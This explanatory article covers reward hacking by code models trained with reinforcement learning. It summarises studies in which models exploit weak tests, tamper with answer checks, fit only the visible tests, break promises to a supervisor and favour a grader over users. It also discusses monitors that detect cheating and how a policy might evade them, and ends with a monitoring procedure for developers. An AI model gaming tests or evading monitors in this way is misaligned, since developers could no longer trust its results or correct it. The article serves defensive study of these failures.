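Exploits can become common when a model trains on weak tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter code model on tests with three known weaknesses and measured its real success with a complete test suite. The pass rate on the weak tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% around update 100 and then fell to 12%.

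### Learning what the grader accepts

Beigi and colleagues also studied what the model learned before it started cheating. At regular points in training, they showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness might let it pass. Two other language models graded the answers.

| Ability or behaviour | Update at which it passed a set threshold |
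| --- | --- |
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Identifying a weakness in the tests | 103 |
| Sustained cheating | 164 |

The answers also helped predict later cheating. Some versions of the model cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts but already did well on all three questions. Twenty updates later, their cheating rate was 37%, compared with only 25% for versions that had cheated in 15–30% of attempts but done poorly on the questions.

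Correcting the reward reduced the cheating but did not remove what the model had learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 updates. After 80 updates they switched back to the weak tests, and the rate returned to 25% in 22 updates, whereas reaching that rate the first time had taken 164.

This kind of learning can carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models in an environment where they could tamper with the check on their answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exploit rate on HumanEval, a different benchmark, rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. The models used a different exploit there, writing code that fitted only the visible tests.

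Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each version on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one coding task, the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

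| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the rate by 16 points for the early version and 78 points for the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also grew on average, though not equally in each.

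None of these three studies trained a policy on a learned critic, so they don't show whether critics are easier to exploit than tests. They do suggest that the risk of exploitation depends on the policy's earlier training as well as the current reward. A policy that has learned to work out what its grader accepts may do the same with a critic.

### Which failures are easier to repair

| | Exploited critic | Exploited tests |
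| --- | --- | --- |
| What the policy uses | Features of the text that tend to accompany correct code | Behaviour the tests don't cover, or flaws in the software that runs them |
| Usual warning sign | Critic scores rise while the test pass rate stalls | The pass rate on training tests rises while the pass rate on other tests stalls |
| What one bad program reveals | That its score is too high, but not why | An input or check that the tests lack |
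| Repair | Label new programs and retrain the critic | Add the missing test or fix the flaw |

Tests are usually easier to repair than critics. Once a developer adds the missing test case, programs that get that case wrong will fail every time. Retraining a critic makes it less likely to give similar programs high scores, but it can't guarantee a low score for any particular program, and it may create errors elsewhere.

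Fixing one weakness may only shift the cheating to another. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model exploited the third instead, and its cheating rate reached 49–61% within 60 updates, depending on which weakness remained. In SpecBench, adding harder tests cut the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 to 9 points for the database task but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

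A learned network can also help protect the tests. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a monitor to detect cheating from the policy's activations as it writes code and from features of the finished files. Adding a strong penalty for detected cheating reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed. A policy might still learn to evade it in a longer run, so the monitor needs the same regular checks as a critic.

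### Monitoring a training run

The simplest way to catch an exploited critic is to compare its scores with test results that play no part in the reward. These invented figures show a typical problem:

| Update | Average critic score | Pass rate on held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 200 | 6.3 | 36% |
| 300 | 7.6 | 37% |
| 400 | 8.8 | 33% |

Between updates 200 and 300, the critic's score keeps rising but the pass rate barely changes. By update 400 the programs are getting worse. A practical procedure for developers is:

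1. Set aside problems and tests before the run, and keep them out of both the reward and the critic's training data.
2. Run the held-out tests on a sample of new programs at least every 50 updates. In *ScalePRM*, some rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while another run progressed smoothly until update 400 and then suddenly collapsed.
3. Make the sample large enough. At a pass rate of 40%, 400 independent programs give a standard error of 2.4 points, so a five-point fall between two checks could be chance. With 1,600 programs, the standard error is 1.2 points.
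4. Track the critic's scores separately for programs that pass and programs that fail. A rising average among the failures is a more direct warning than a rising average overall. Also record answer length, the share of comments and the share of invalid code, because the Skywork run collapsed with falling scores.
5. If the scores and the pass rate diverge, pause training and read some of the highest-scoring failures. Then return to a version from before the divergence, since a policy that has already learned an exploit may quickly use it again.
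6. Run the tests on fresh programs from the policy, add the results to the critic's training data and retrain it. Include the overrated failures, but keep some older programs so that the critic still recognises earlier exploits. Check the new critic on problems it hasn't seen before resuming.
7. Stop when the held-out pass rate no longer improves, even if the critic's score is still rising. Keep the version with the best pass rate and measure it once more on a second set of unused tests, because choosing the best of many checks also favours lucky results.
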